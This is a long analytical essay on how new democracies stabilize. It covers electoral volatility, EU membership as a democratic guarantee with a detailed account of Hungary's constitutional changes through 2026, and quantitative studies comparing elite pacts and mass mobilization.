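Mainwaring and Zoco (2007), in *Secuencias políticas y estabilización de la competencia partidista*, studied how much party systems change from one election to the next in 47 countries. They used a standard measure, electoral volatility, which adds up the percentage points each party gained or lost and divides by two, because one party's gain is another's loss. In Spain between 1979 and 1982, UCD lost 28 points and the Communists 7, while the Socialists gained 18 and Alianza Popular's alliance 20. These changes add up to 73 points, so volatility was at least 36.

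| When the democracy began | Countries | Average volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 or earlier | 16 | 9.4 |
| 1946 to 1976 | 10 | 17.0 |
| 1977 or later | 21 | 36.6 |

Country averages ranged from 3.3 in the United States to 59.2 in Ukraine. Spain averaged 17.0 despite its 1982 election, Hungary 25.1, the Czech Republic 25.7 and Poland 46.6.

Mainwaring and Zoco found that a democracy's founding date made more difference to its electoral volatility than any other factor they tested. Its age at each election made no measurable difference once they controlled for founding date, economic growth, inflation, the number of parties and presidential government. This does not support the idea that young democracies simply need time for voters to grow attached to parties. With everything else at its average, their model predicted volatility of about 7 for a parliamentary democracy founded in 1850, 16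 for one founded in 1945, 24 for 1980 and 31 for 1992. Countries that began with high volatility mostly kept it. Across the 21 countries with enough elections, the correlation between volatility at the start and volatility six elections later was 0.58.

They explain this by the different roles parties played in older democracies and later transitions. In the older democracies, socialist and Christian democratic parties had campaigned for the vote and built unions, clubs and newspapers around their members, who passed their loyalty on to their children. In most later transitions, people got the vote without a party's help. Television also arrived before the parties had built lasting support, so a candidate could reach millions of people without an organization. In 1988 the future Brazilian president Fernando Henrique Cardoso told one of them that owning a television network mattered more than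 having a party for winning office in Brazil.

The date a democracy was founded may also reflect other differences between countries. Many of the newest democracies were poor or had just left communism, and the main models control for economic growth but not for a country's wealth. Nor can the date explain why electoral volatility was twice as high in Romania, at 53.0, as in Hungary, since both held their first free elections in 1990. Some of the difference comes from politicians who split, merged or abandoned their parties, because the measure counts a vote for a new party the same as a voter's change of mind. In a later study of 58 countries, Mainwaring, Gervasoni and España-Nájera counted votes for new parties separately.

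Later evidence from Latin America adds to the doubt that time alone stabilizes party systems. *Periodization and Party System Institutionalization in Latin America* reports that electoral volatility rose steadily for three decades after the transitions of the 1980s, and that the established party systems of Peru, Venezuela, Ecuador, Colombia and Bolivia largely collapsed.

The parties that negotiate founding terms may not survive to defend them. UCD, which had the largest share in writing Spain's constitution, dissolved within five years of the referendum that approved it. The constitution survived the party because the Socialists had helped write it and because Alianza Popular, which had been divided over it in 1978, came to defend it.

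## European Community and Union membership as a guarantee, and the Hungarian test

A party that writes a constitution can disappear, as Spain's UCD did five years later, and leave its successors to decide whether to keep its promises. Several countries that left dictatorship after 1974 therefore also sought a guarantee abroad, from the European Economic Community, a common market that six western European states founded in 1957 and that became part of the European Union (EU) in 1993.

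The Community admits only democracies, so politicians who want its market and subsidies have a reason to hold fair elections. Business owners who fear a left-wing government have less reason to want the army back, because they know that the Community's rules on trade and competition will limit what any government can do to them. Once a country has joined, a coup would put its exports, farm payments and citizens' right to work abroad at risk. Old elites may then feel less need for protections of their own, such as Chile's appointed senators. However, the Community has much more power over applicants than over members, because it can refuse to admit a country but has no procedure for expelling one.

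### Spain's letter of 1962 and the Greek precedent

In January 1962 Willi Birkelbach, a German Social Democrat, wrote a report for the Community's parliamentary assembly that reserved membership for states with truly democratic practices. The next month Franco's foreign minister, Fernando María Castiella, wrote to ask for talks on an association that might lead to membership. The Community acknowledged his letter but did not act on it. In June, 118 Spaniards from the opposition at home and in exile met at a European congress in Munich and asked the Community to insist on democracy. Franco's government banished or confined several of them when they returned.

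Spain signed a trade agreement with the European Community in 1970, but the Community refused to open accession talks while Franco lived. The refusal did not visibly shorten his rule. But by the time he died, the Community was buying nearly half of Spain's exports, so many employers had a practical reason to want a government the Community would accept.

Greece was the first of the new democracies to join the European Community. Konstantinos Karamanlis, who had returned from exile in July 1974 when the junta collapsed, legalized the Communist Party and held an election in November. His party, New Democracy, won 54 per cent of the vote and 220 of the 300 seats. In December voters abolished the monarchy. In June 1975 New Democracy passed a new constitution with only its own votes, after the opposition walked out in protest at the powers the text gave the president. That August, courts sentenced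 the leaders of the 1967 coup to death, and Karamanlis's government at once commuted the sentences to life in prison.

Karamanlis applied for membership that same month. In January 1976 the European Commission, the Community's executive, advised that Greece should first go through a preparatory period of unspecified length, because its economy was weak and it was in dispute with Turkey. Karamanlis protested to the member governments. In February the Council of their ministers rejected the Commission's advice and agreed unanimously to open negotiations. The ministers were more worried that a rebuff would harm Greek democracy than they were about the Greek economy.

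Greece joined the European Community in January 1981. That October the Socialists under Andreas Papandreou, who had campaigned against membership, won the election. Papandreou kept Greece in the Community and bargained for more money. In 1986 his party removed the presidential powers it had objected to but kept the rest of the constitution. One party had written the constitution, but its opponents came to accept it, partly because they could win elections under it and change what they most disliked.

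### Applicants in Iberia and Eastern Europe

The Community influenced Portugal even before the country applied to join. In July 1975, at the height of the revolution, the member governments declared that they could support only a pluralist democracy, and in October they approved emergency loans. The loans encouraged the moderates, but Portuguese officers and party leaders settled the outcome in November. Portugal and Spain both applied in 1977 but did not join until January 1986, in large part because France feared competition from their farmers.

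Spain was still an applicant when Tejero seized Congress in 1981. The prospect of membership did not deter him, and the king and the generals stopped him. In 1985 Congress approved the accession treaty without a vote against. The Socialists, then in government, wanted entry as much as the employers did, so the Community did not have to impose anything on them. In Portugal the Community may have mattered more to the economic settlement. Its treaty allowed public ownership but restricted the subsidies and protection that state firms relied on, which strengthened the case for the privatizations of 1989.

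In all three southern countries, the decisive choices came before accession. Membership therefore explains why these democracies survived better than it explains why they began, and even its effect on survival is hard to separate from that of growing wealth.

In June 1993, EU leaders meeting in Copenhagen set membership conditions for applicants from the former communist countries. A candidate needed stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needed a market economy that could withstand competition, and the ability to apply EU law.

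In 1997 the Commission judged that Slovakia, under its prime minister, Vladimír Mečiar, failed the political condition for membership, the only such verdict among ten postcommunist applicants. Mečiar did not change course. His party came first in the 1998 election with 27 per cent of the vote but could not find enough allies for a majority. Four opposition parties formed a government, and Slovakia soon caught up with the other candidates. Milada Vachudova, in *Europe Undivided* (2005), argued that the EU had most influence where it strengthened liberal politicians against illiberal ones. Slovakia fits this well, though its voters still had to remove Mečiar from power themselves.

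Eight postcommunist countries, including Slovakia and Hungary, joined the EU in May 2004. After that, the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out.

### Hungary: two large majorities, one new constitution

Two-thirds of the deputies in Hungary's single-chamber parliament could amend the constitution that the round table rewrote in 1989, without a referendum or a second vote after an election. The negotiators expected several medium-sized parties, none of which could reach two-thirds alone. In April 1990 the winner of the first election, the Hungarian Democratic Forum, made a private pact with the Free Democrats, the largest opposition party. They reduced the number of laws that needed a two-thirds majority and made it harder for parliament to remove a prime minister. In return, a Free Democrat, Árpád Göncz, became president.

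The electoral law of 1989 was supposed to prevent two-thirds majorities, but it soon produced them. The Socialists and the Free Democrats together won a two-thirds majority in 1994. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and its small Christian democratic ally won another in 2010, when they took 173 of the 176 single-member districts.

| Election | Winner | List vote | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
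| 1994 | Socialists and Free Democrats | 52.7% | 278 of 386 | 72.0% |
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | about 54% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

The coalition of 1994 could have written a constitution alone, but in 1995 it added a clause that required four-fifths of the deputies to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one. It also set up a committee in which the opposition could block a text. The project stalled in 1996, when some Socialists withheld their votes from the committee's outline. The two governing parties had recently been enemies, so each had reason to fear a constitution written to suit the other. The Socialists, as the former ruling party, also needed to prove that they were democrats, both at home and in Brussels,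 where Hungary had just applied for membership. The application gave the coalition another reason for restraint, though it is impossible to say how much it mattered.

None of this restrained Fidesz in 2010. It was effectively one party, it saw the 1989 settlement as a bargain with communists, and Hungary had already been in the EU for six years. The four-fifths clause could itself be repealed by a two-thirds vote, which Fidesz used to repeal it. Pinochet's advisers had noticed the same gap in Chile's 1980 constitution and closed it in 1989.

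Parliament passed Fidesz's new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, in April 2011 by 262 votes to 44. Most of the opposition boycotted the drafting, and there was no referendum. József Szájer, one of the main drafters, said he had written the text on his iPad.

Fidesz then built enclaves of its own. "Cardinal laws" on subjects such as the courts, the media and elections needed a two-thirds vote to change, and loyalists took posts with terms of up to twelve years. A later government with an ordinary majority would have had to work around them, as Chile's did after 1990. Fidesz's new electoral law shrank parliament to 199 seats, filled 106 of them from single-member districts and abolished the second round. It also let a winning candidate's party add the votes she had not needed to its national list, so a victory by 30,000 votes to 20,000 added 9,999. With the opposition divided, Fidesz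 kept its two-thirds majority in 2014 with less than 45 per cent of the vote.

### What the EU could do to a member

Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, governments can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the others agree that it is seriously and persistently breaching the Union's values. The European Parliament began the preliminary stage against Hungary in September 2018. Poland's government, which faced the same procedure, promised to veto any penalty on Hungary, and Orbán promised to do the same for Poland. The ministers held hearings but never voted.

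Lawsuits could overturn particular laws but not the system Orbán had built. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had unlawfully cut judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, but by then the government had filled many of the senior posts, and a number of the judges took compensation instead of returning. In *The European Union's Authoritarian Equilibrium* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Kelemen argued that membership, which was meant to guarantee democracy, had in some ways helped Orbán. In his account, EU money paid for projects that enriched Orbán's allies, discontented Hungarians could emigrate freely, and the European People's Party, the EU's main centre-right alliance, shielded Fidesz because it wanted Fidesz's seats in the European Parliament.

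The EU's strongest tool was a 2020 regulation that lets member governments suspend payments by qualified majority rather than unanimity. It applies when breaches of the rule of law endanger the EU budget, so it protects democracy only indirectly. In December 2022 governments used it to freeze about €6.3 billion for Hungary, 55 per cent of the commitments under three programmes, because of corruption risks and rigged procurement. The Commission withheld other money under separate rules, and a year later released about €10 billion of it after Hungary passed judicial reforms. Orbán was threatening to block aid to Ukraine at the time, and critics saw the release as a trade for his cooperation.

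Orbán accepted years of lost EU money without dismantling his system. Part of the frozen sum lapsed, and UNN's *Hungary could receive €4.2 billion from the EU* put the remainder in 2026 at about €4.2 billion.

### The defeat of April 2026

Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the party in 2024 after a Fidesz president of Hungary pardoned a man convicted in a child abuse cover-up. On 12 April 2026 his party, Tisza, won the election on a turnout of 79 per cent. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that the winner and loser had nearly the same shares of votes and seats as in 2022, with Fidesz now the loser. Tisza won 141 seats, eight more than it needed to change the constitution (*Macaristan parlamentosu Cumhurbaşkanı'nı görevden alacak yasa değişikliğini kabul etti*, 2026). Orbán's electoral law was designed on the assumption that Fidesz would always be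 the largest party.

Magyar campaigned on a promise to unlock the frozen money, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. But prices had also risen faster in Hungary than anywhere else in the EU in 2023, the economy had stagnated, and the pardon had damaged Fidesz among its own voters. It is therefore impossible to know how the election would have gone without the freeze.

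The effect of the money on the new government is easier to see. In May Magyar and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on terms for €16.4 billion. Hungary had to meet 27 main conditions, which Orbán had faced since 2022, and more than a hundred others. By the end of August the government said it had met them. It joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, strengthened an anti-corruption authority and moved to close the foundations through which Fidesz had controlled universities, according to Il Foglio's *Funds released to Hungary* (2026). Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reported the end of the 2022 funding curbs on 13 October. A month later the Commission was about to approve another €10 billion, according to Euronews' *Commission set to approve Hungary’s €10bn in post-pandemic aid* (2026). About €2 billion stayed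 blocked over asylum, child protection and academic freedom.

The same conditions had little effect on Orbán for more than three years but produced results within four months under Magyar. As in Slovakia, outside pressure worked when the government already wanted to comply. Such pressure may become harder to apply, because Italy's government wants the EU to drop rule-of-law conditions on funding from its 2028–34 budget.

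### Amendments against the old government

Tisza used its majority at once. In June parliament passed the 16th amendment to the Fundamental Law by 135 votes to 50 (Bayer 2026, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*). It bars anyone who has been prime minister for a total of eight years since 1990 from holding the office again. Orbán, with 20 years, is the only person it currently excludes.

The 17th amendment went much further. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to six, with Fidesz boycotting the session, according to CNA's *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, a Fidesz appointee who could have sent the new government's laws to the Constitutional Court. It also required the court's judges to retire at 70 and limited deputies to 12 years in parliament. According to Cicero's *Péter Magyar festigt seine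 Macht* (2026), five of the 15 constitutional judges would have to go, among them the court's president, Péter Polt. Another, Csaba Hende, lost his post because judges must be eligible for parliament and he had sat there for more than 12 years. Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July and left office the next day.

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepted that the government had a mandate to undo the damage of the Fidesz years but objected to its methods. The public had five days to comment on the draft, and the government did not use the constitution's existing procedure for impeaching the president. The group also compared the judges' retirement age with the one Fidesz had used against judges in 2011. Magyar's defenders can reply that the Constitutional Court, led by Polt, would have decided an impeachment.

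András Baka's opinion is especially relevant here because Fidesz cut short his own term as president of the Supreme Court in 2012, and he later won a case over it in Strasbourg. He told the BBC that he fully agreed with removing Sulyok, since a regime built to survive electoral defeat is very hard to take apart. He opposed only the limit on deputies, because it restricts whom people may vote for. That limit is the hardest part to justify as a repair. It will first apply in 2030. Magyar Nemzet, a daily close to Fidesz, calculated in *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026) that it would exclude half the deputies of the two opposition groups and none from Tisza.

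Fidesz now needed a court whose powers it had limited. Its fourth amendment, in 2013, let the judges check only whether parliament had followed the right procedure for an amendment. In August 2026 a majority of the court kept to that limit, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Megszólalt az alkotmányjogász* (2026). Sulyok had also asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law but whose opinions are not binding. Its members visited Budapest in October and also discussed the planned new constitution, according to Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026). The EU released its money in the same months. Its conditions covered procurement and prosecutors, not how a government removed a president.

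### The drafting plan of December 2026 and the talks of 1989

On 4 December 2026 Magyar announced how Hungary would write a new constitution, and mocked the present one as the work of two men on a tablet (Holló 2026, *Van egy Alaptörvényünk, amit ketten írtak tableten, Józsi meg Geri*). The public may comment until 15 January 2027 on the draft law that sets out the procedure, and parliament could pass it in February. Drafting the constitution should then take about a year.

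The draft law creates a body of 40 members. The governing party would nominate ten, the opposition parties in parliament six, and parties without seats four. Seven would come from civic groups that have worked on the rule of law or fundamental rights in the past five years, and ten from law faculties and the Academy of Sciences. The bar, the judges' council and the chief prosecutor would name one each. According to Infostart's *Kérdőíven és e-mailben is véleményezhető az alkotmányozás folyamata* (2026), the body would meet in public, and the government would write the text from the body's proposals. Parliament would then vote on the text, and a referendum would have to confirm it.

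| | Round table of 1989 | Proposal of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic mandate | None of the participants had won a free election | The government won about 54% of the vote |
| Who could block the text | The ruling party, and any group in the Opposition Round Table | The governing party, and voters in the referendum |
| Who writes it | Experts from all sides | The government |
| Publicity | Mostly closed committees | Public sessions and documents |

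The 2026 plan is more open than the 1989 talks and has an electoral mandate, but its six opposition members can only advise, and Tisza can pass whatever text the government writes. Small parties outside parliament, including the Socialists, welcomed their seats. However, Illik (2026), in *Nem szexi téma az alkotmányozás, de azzá lehet tenni*, reported in October that two civic groups had received no answer to an August letter asking for a working group on the procedure. One of their leaders wanted a constitution that the losers of the next election would also regard as their own. *Itt van kilenc lépés* (2026), an opinion piece in 444, warned of another empty consultation and proposed an assembly of randomly chosen citizens. Hungarians have reason for such doubts, since Fidesz also sent voters a questionnaire before it adopted the Fundamental Law.

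The referendum could be a real constraint, as Chile's voters showed when they rejected two one-sided drafts. The Fundamental Law forbids referendums on amending it, but in Infostart's *Az alkotmány nem dönthet el minden társadalmi kérdést* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Péter Stánicz argues that a wholly new constitution can set the conditions for its own validity. He also warns that an online questionnaire leaves out people without the skills or money to use it.

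How long the new constitution lasts will depend heavily on its amendment rule. Ancsy's *új alkotmánynak széles társadalmi részvételre, nyilvános vitákra, politikai konszenzusra kell épülnie* (2026) reports that Magyar told parliament in June that neither the transition-era constitution nor the 2011 law had come to belong to the whole nation. Both let two-thirds of a single chamber rewrite them, and the winning party has taken that many seats at every election since 2010. Magyar has also promised a new electoral law, to apply from the next election, but HotNews' *Peter Magyar promite o nouă Constituție și o nouă lege electorală* (2026) reports that he wants to adopt the constitution first. If the new constitution keeps the old threshold and the new electoral law keeps the winner's bonus, whoever wins in 2030 could rewrite the constitution again.

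## Pacts and mobilization in the statistics: which new democracies last

Individual countries support contradictory conclusions about how to found a lasting democracy. Portugal's began amid strikes and land occupations and has survived for fifty years. Hungary's began with lawyers negotiating at a round table, and within a generation one party had rewritten its rules. Venezuela's pact lasted forty years before the system around it collapsed. Researchers have therefore compared many transitions at once. They still disagree, partly because they use different lists of cases and partly because some classify a transition as a pact while others classify the same one as a protest movement.

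### Kadivar's 112 new democracies

Mohammad Ali Kadivar tested Huntington's claim that popular movements seldom found lasting democracies. He listed 112 democracies that began in 80 countries between 1960 and 2010. Unarmed mass campaigns had preceded 65 of them, and 39 of those survived. Of the 47 that began without such a campaign, 25 survived.

The survival rates are 60 and 53 per cent, a gap that could easily arise by chance among so few cases. The raw counts also don't adjust for age, and a democracy founded in 2008 has had far less time to fail than one founded in 1978. Kadivar therefore used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that a democracy will break down in a given year if it has lasted until then. Whether a campaign had taken place made no significant difference in these models either, but the length of the campaign did make a difference.

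Each additional year of campaigning multiplied the risk of breakdown by about 0.82. Two years cut the risk by a third, and six years, the figure Kadivar gives for Spain, cut it by about 69 per cent. If a democracy with no campaign behind it had a 5 per cent risk of breakdown every year, its chance of lasting twenty years would be about 36 per cent. After a six-year campaign, the yearly risk would be about 1.55 per cent and the chance of lasting twenty years about 73 per cent. The 5 per cent is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each year of protest reduces the risk by the same proportion.

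Kadivar attributes the result to organization. A crowd can bring down a weakened ruler in a few weeks without building a lasting organization. A movement that has to survive years of repression needs local branches, a way to replace arrested leaders and a way to settle internal disputes. After the transition, its members can staff the new government and its parties and keep them in touch with ordinary citizens. Members who stay outside the government can resist it if it abuses its power.

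Egypt, whose uprising came just after the period Kadivar studied, fits this account. Protesters removed President Hosni Mubarak in 18 days in 2011, and the army overthrew his elected successor in 2013. Czechoslovakia is an exception. Protests there brought down the communist government within weeks in 1989, and both successor states are still democracies.

The study includes only campaigns that ended in a democracy, so it cannot show that a longer struggle makes victory more likely. Long campaigns may also result from conditions that themselves help democracy last. Strong unions and churches, for example, can both sustain years of protest and defend the democracy afterwards, and a statistical model can adjust for such differences only if somebody has measured them.

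### South Africa: a long campaign that ended in a pact

Kadivar traced the mechanism in South Africa. Black workers went on strike in Durban in 1973, and school students rose up in Soweto in 1976. In 1983 several hundred civic, student, church and women's groups formed the United Democratic Front (UDF), and two years later unions founded a new federation, COSATU. The government declared a national state of emergency in 1986 and detained thousands of activists. Local groups had to train replacements and make decisions without their leaders.

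President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC) and released Nelson Mandela in February 1990. Formal talks began in December 1991 but broke down the next year over the majority needed to pass a constitution and over a massacre of township residents at Boipatong. The ANC and the trade union federation COSATU responded in August 1992 with a two-day strike by millions of workers. In September, soldiers of Ciskei, a nominally independent territory set up by the apartheid state, killed 28 ANC marchers. Later that month, Mandela and de Klerk agreed that an elected assembly would write the constitution.

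The ANC also made concessions. Joe Slovo, a leader of its Communist allies, proposed that the ANC share power for a fixed period and protect civil servants' jobs. The interim constitution of 1993 entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats to cabinet posts for up to five years. It also set 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect. In April 1994 the ANC won 63 per cent of the vote, short of the two-thirds it needed to write the final text alone. A new Constitutional Court checked the final text against the principles and sent the first version back in 1996.

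People from the movement filled many of the new posts. Cyril Ramaphosa, who had led the mineworkers' union, chaired the assembly that wrote the constitution, and Trevor Manuel of the UDF became finance minister. Others opposed the government they had helped to elect. COSATU, an ANC ally, called strikes against privatization. The Treatment Action Campaign, whose founder Zackie Achmat had been an anti-apartheid activist, won a court case in 2002 that forced the government to provide a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies. When the ANC fell to 40 per cent of the vote in 2024, it accepted the loss of its majority and formed a government with its main rival.

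This supports Kadivar's account, but other explanations fit too. The UDF dissolved in 1991, and the movement lost many organizers to parliament and the civil service. The ANC then governed without serious competition for thirty years. The guarantees of 1993 may have done as much as the years of protest to persuade the white minority and its army to accept majority rule. Researchers could code South Africa as a long campaign or as a pact, and it would count as a success for either.

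### What the studies that favour pacts compare

In *Transitional Modes of Democratization and Democratic Outcomes* (2010), Gary Stradiotto and Sujian Guo sorted transitions by who led them. Rulers could democratize the regime themselves, cooperate with the opposition, or collapse under pressure from it, or a foreign power could intervene. Countries with cooperative transitions, the category closest to a pact, later reached higher levels of democracy and were less likely to return to dictatorship.

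Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz's data set covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and records the event that ended each one, such as a lost election, an uprising, a coup, a civil war or a change of rules by the ruling group. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), they argue that regimes built around a party or an army are more likely to negotiate their exit than regimes built around one man. Party members and officers can expect to keep careers and allies after they lose power, whereas a personal ruler and his circle may lose everything. Regimes that end through negotiation are more likely to be followed by democracy than those that end by force.

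This does not contradict Kadivar, because Geddes and her colleagues study what follows a dictatorship, which is often another dictatorship, while Kadivar leaves those cases out and studies how long the democracies lasted. A pact could make democracy more likely to begin without making it last longer. The type of regime could also explain both the pact and the democracy, since party-based regimes tolerate more organized opposition than personal ones.

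### When negotiations succeed

Comparisons of pacts with other transitions usually leave out talks that collapsed. Since 1974, rulers in a political crisis have opened direct negotiations with their opponents about changing the regime at least 45 times. Democratization followed in 29 cases. Nine sets of talks broke down, and seven ended in an agreement that changed the leadership without bringing democracy.

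One way to analyse as few as 45 attempts is qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that nearly always precede the outcome. Here it identifies two routes to democratization. In the first, trade unions took part in the negotiations. This happened in 16 attempts, and democratization followed in all of them, compared with 13 of the other 29. In the second, the country began as a party or military dictatorship, and the Catholic Church or an opposition party that had existed for years took part in the talks. The two routes together account for about 69 per cent of the successes.

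Unions can threaten credibly because a strike damages the economy and is harder to repress than a demonstration. They can also promise credibly because they have experience of bargaining and can usually get their members to return to work. A moderate negotiator needs both abilities, which often conflict. In Benin and Mali in 1991, unions helped to secure democracy even though neither country had the kind of regime that usually negotiates. In 2013, Tunisia's main union federation mediated between the parties.

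In the analysis, talks succeed if the country's democracy score rises within three years. Taiwan's 1990 talks therefore count as a failure, although Taiwan freely elected its whole parliament in 1992 and its president in 1996. Societies with unions strong enough to win a place in the talks might also have democratized anyway. Even so, talks between a few leaders succeeded most reliably when one of them could call a strike, which is hard to reconcile with the view that pacts are an alternative to popular organization.

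### How the coding of a single case changes the result

Researchers can classify Spain's transition as a case of mass mobilization or of elite pact, depending on what they code. Kadivar counts the six years of unarmed campaigning before the dictatorship ended. Olar and Neundorf (2024), in *Winds of change*, code the event that ended it, which they classify as an elite pact between the king and Franco's political class. Both descriptions are defensible, since strikes were spreading in the same year that Franco's parliament voted for its own replacement.

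The table shows how the choice changes Kadivar's raw counts when first Spain, and then five surviving democracies, are moved from the campaign group to the other group.

| Coding | Survived after a campaign | Survived without one | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original counts | 39 of 65 (60.0%) | 25 of 47 (53.2%) | +6.8 |
| Spain moved | 38 of 64 (59.4%) | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | +5.2 |
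| Five survivors moved | 34 of 60 (56.7%) | 30 of 52 (57.7%) | −1.0 |

Reclassifying five cases is enough to reverse the gap. Poland, Uruguay, Chile, Brazil and South Africa all had both large protests and negotiated terms, so a researcher could easily find five arguable cases. Kadivar's result on the length of campaigns does not depend on this gap, but it does depend on when a campaign is said to have begun. Dating South Africa's from 1983 instead of 1973 makes it ten years shorter.

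Haggard and Kaufman tried to reduce the problem by reading the history of each transition to find out why the rulers had accepted democracy. In *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012) they counted a transition as driven by distributive conflict if poorer groups, or organizations acting for them, had threatened the rulers' hold on power and the cost of repression had apparently led the rulers to give way. Just over half of the transitions between 1980 and 2000 met this test. Their book *Dictators and Democrats* (2016) extends the work to 78 transitions and 25 returns to authoritarian rule. They found that protest-driven and elite-led routes were both common and that protest depended more on people's capacity to organize than on inequality. They suggest that democracies created through mass mobilization may put more checks on their governments. Unlike Kadivar's test, theirs excludes a movement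 of students and professionals demanding free elections.

Even regime changes that the people in power at least partly steer are more likely after mass mobilization. *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen 2026), a brief for the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which collects expert ratings of political systems, summarizes a study of such changes in 173 countries between 1900 and 2019. They made up about 35 per cent of all regime changes since 1789. The chance of one was below 2 per cent in an ordinary year, and between 3 and 5 per cent if the country had seen mass mobilization the year before.

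These changes did not always bring democracy. Rulers may liberalize to prevent a revolution, or they may use disorder as a reason to take more power. Nonviolent movements preceded both democratizing and non-democratizing changes, while violent movements preceded only non-democratizing ones, such as self-coups, in which a sitting leader overthrows his own constitution. Kiflemariam and Knutsen say the evidence on violence is less robust than the rest. If protest makes a negotiated reform more likely, classifying that reform as "elite-led" understates the protesters' role.

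### Whether excluded citizens value democracy less

Critics of pacts have long argued that people who had no part in founding a democracy will care less about it. Olar and Neundorf tested this with surveys of nearly 500,000 people in 78 democracies. They classed 14 of the countries' transitions as elite-centred and 36 as citizen-centred, while the other 28 countries had been democracies since at least 1946. Respondents said how far they agreed that democracy is the best form of government, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

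People who were 15 or older during an elite-centred transition scored about 1.8 points lower than those who grew up later or in an old democracy, after controls for age, education, income per head and corruption. For citizen-centred transitions the difference was close to zero. In a comparison limited to countries that had been through a transition, the older generation scored about one point lower after an elite-centred transition and one point higher after a citizen-centred one.

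Older people may differ from younger ones for reasons unrelated to a transition. The study therefore also compared the gap between generations in new democracies with the same gap in old ones, using 1989 as a stand-in for the year of transition. In this comparison, both kinds of transition lowered support, and elite-centred ones lowered it more. The paper reports a difference of about 65 per cent but describes it in two inconsistent ways. A citizen effect of one point implies an elite effect of 1.65 points if the elite effect is 65 per cent larger, but nearly 2.9 points if the citizen effect is 65 per cent smaller.

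Either way, the effects are small on a scale of 100. The large number of respondents also provides less certainty than it seems to, because the type of transition varies between countries and only 14 countries had the elite type. That group includes coups and civil wars as well as pacts, so it does not isolate the effect of negotiation. Elections that ended a dictatorship count as citizen-centred, even if the old rulers had designed the electoral law. The study treats the fall of communism in Eastern Europe as mostly citizen-centred, except in the former Soviet republics. Hungary therefore counts as citizen-centred despite its round-table talks, while Spain is in the elite group.

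Lower corruption, more public spending and higher income were associated with greater support for democracy after both types of transition. A government that inherits an unpopular pact can therefore win some support through its performance. But economic growth was associated with lower support after elite-centred transitions. Olar and Neundorf suspect that citizens in those countries saw the old elites taking the gains, but they did not test this.

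### A limited period in which protest brought democracy

Nearly all these studies assume that protest had the same effect in 1930 as in 1990. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Only a Moment in Time?*, using data from 1900 to 2019. They estimated each non-democracy's chance of becoming a democracy the following year. They counted a country as a democracy if it scored above 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. They counted it as mobilized during a campaign for democratic reform with at least 1,000 participants, and for two years afterwards. The model also controlled for income, population and years under authoritarian rule.

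Dahl and colleagues let the estimated effect of a campaign change over the 120 years, whereas an ordinary model of this kind produces one number for the whole period. They described the effect with a spline, a smooth curve made of segments joined at particular years, and added joins only where these improved the model. They then repeated the estimate on many resampled versions of the data to see how much the curve might vary by chance.

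A more flexible model will always fit past data better, so they used the Akaike information criterion to check whether the improvement was worth the added complexity. The criterion measures fit and subtracts a penalty for every extra parameter. In their version, scores nearer zero are better. The model with constant effects scored −1037.4. Letting the effect of mobilization vary raised the score to −1020.0, while varying any other element raised it to −1032.4 at best.

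For most of the twentieth century, the estimated effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It became clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and was no longer significant by about 2014. The estimate also rises briefly in the early 1900s, but the authors warn against interpreting this rise because few countries had campaigns then. To test whether a few famous cases produced the pattern, they changed outcomes at random. They would have had to turn more than 20 successful campaigns into failures to flatten the peak noticeably. The later decline is less robust, because turning about ten failures since 2010 into successes would have removed much of it.

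The model covers only the onset of democracy, so it cannot show whether democracy survives. A country leaves the comparison when it becomes a democracy and returns only if its democracy breaks down. A democracy that collapsed after five years therefore counts as the same success as one that still stands. The study treats breakdown as a separate question because the factors that predict democratization predict its reversal poorly. Its results and Kadivar's can both be true, but his cases run from 1960 to 2010, a period that includes the rise and peak of the effect but ends before the decline is over. Too few democracies have emerged from protest since 2014 to show whether a long campaign still helps them survive.

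For most of the twentieth century, protest campaigns made authoritarian rulers more likely to lose office, though another authoritarian ruler usually took over. After 1945, campaigns also made coup attempts more likely. The link with coup attempts had disappeared by the mid-1990s, and the link with rulers' removal by about 2010.

Dahl and colleagues checked several explanations against these dates:

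- Countries with campaigns in the 1980s and 1990s were on average poorer than other dictatorships, so wealth does not explain the peak. Leaving out any one region of the world did not remove the pattern either.
- Campaigns became smaller during the peak years and larger after 2010, the opposite of what one would expect if size were decisive.
- The share of campaigns with coordinated leadership fell during the peak and rose afterwards. Organization therefore does not explain when protest brought democracy, although it may still explain which democracies lasted.
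- Physical repression was lower in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1970s and 1980s, and dictatorships with campaigns were by then less repressive than those without.

These indicators are crude because none of them measures how well a government divides its opponents or whether it withdraws reforms it promised, as Sudan's generals did after the uprising that removed Omar al-Bashir.

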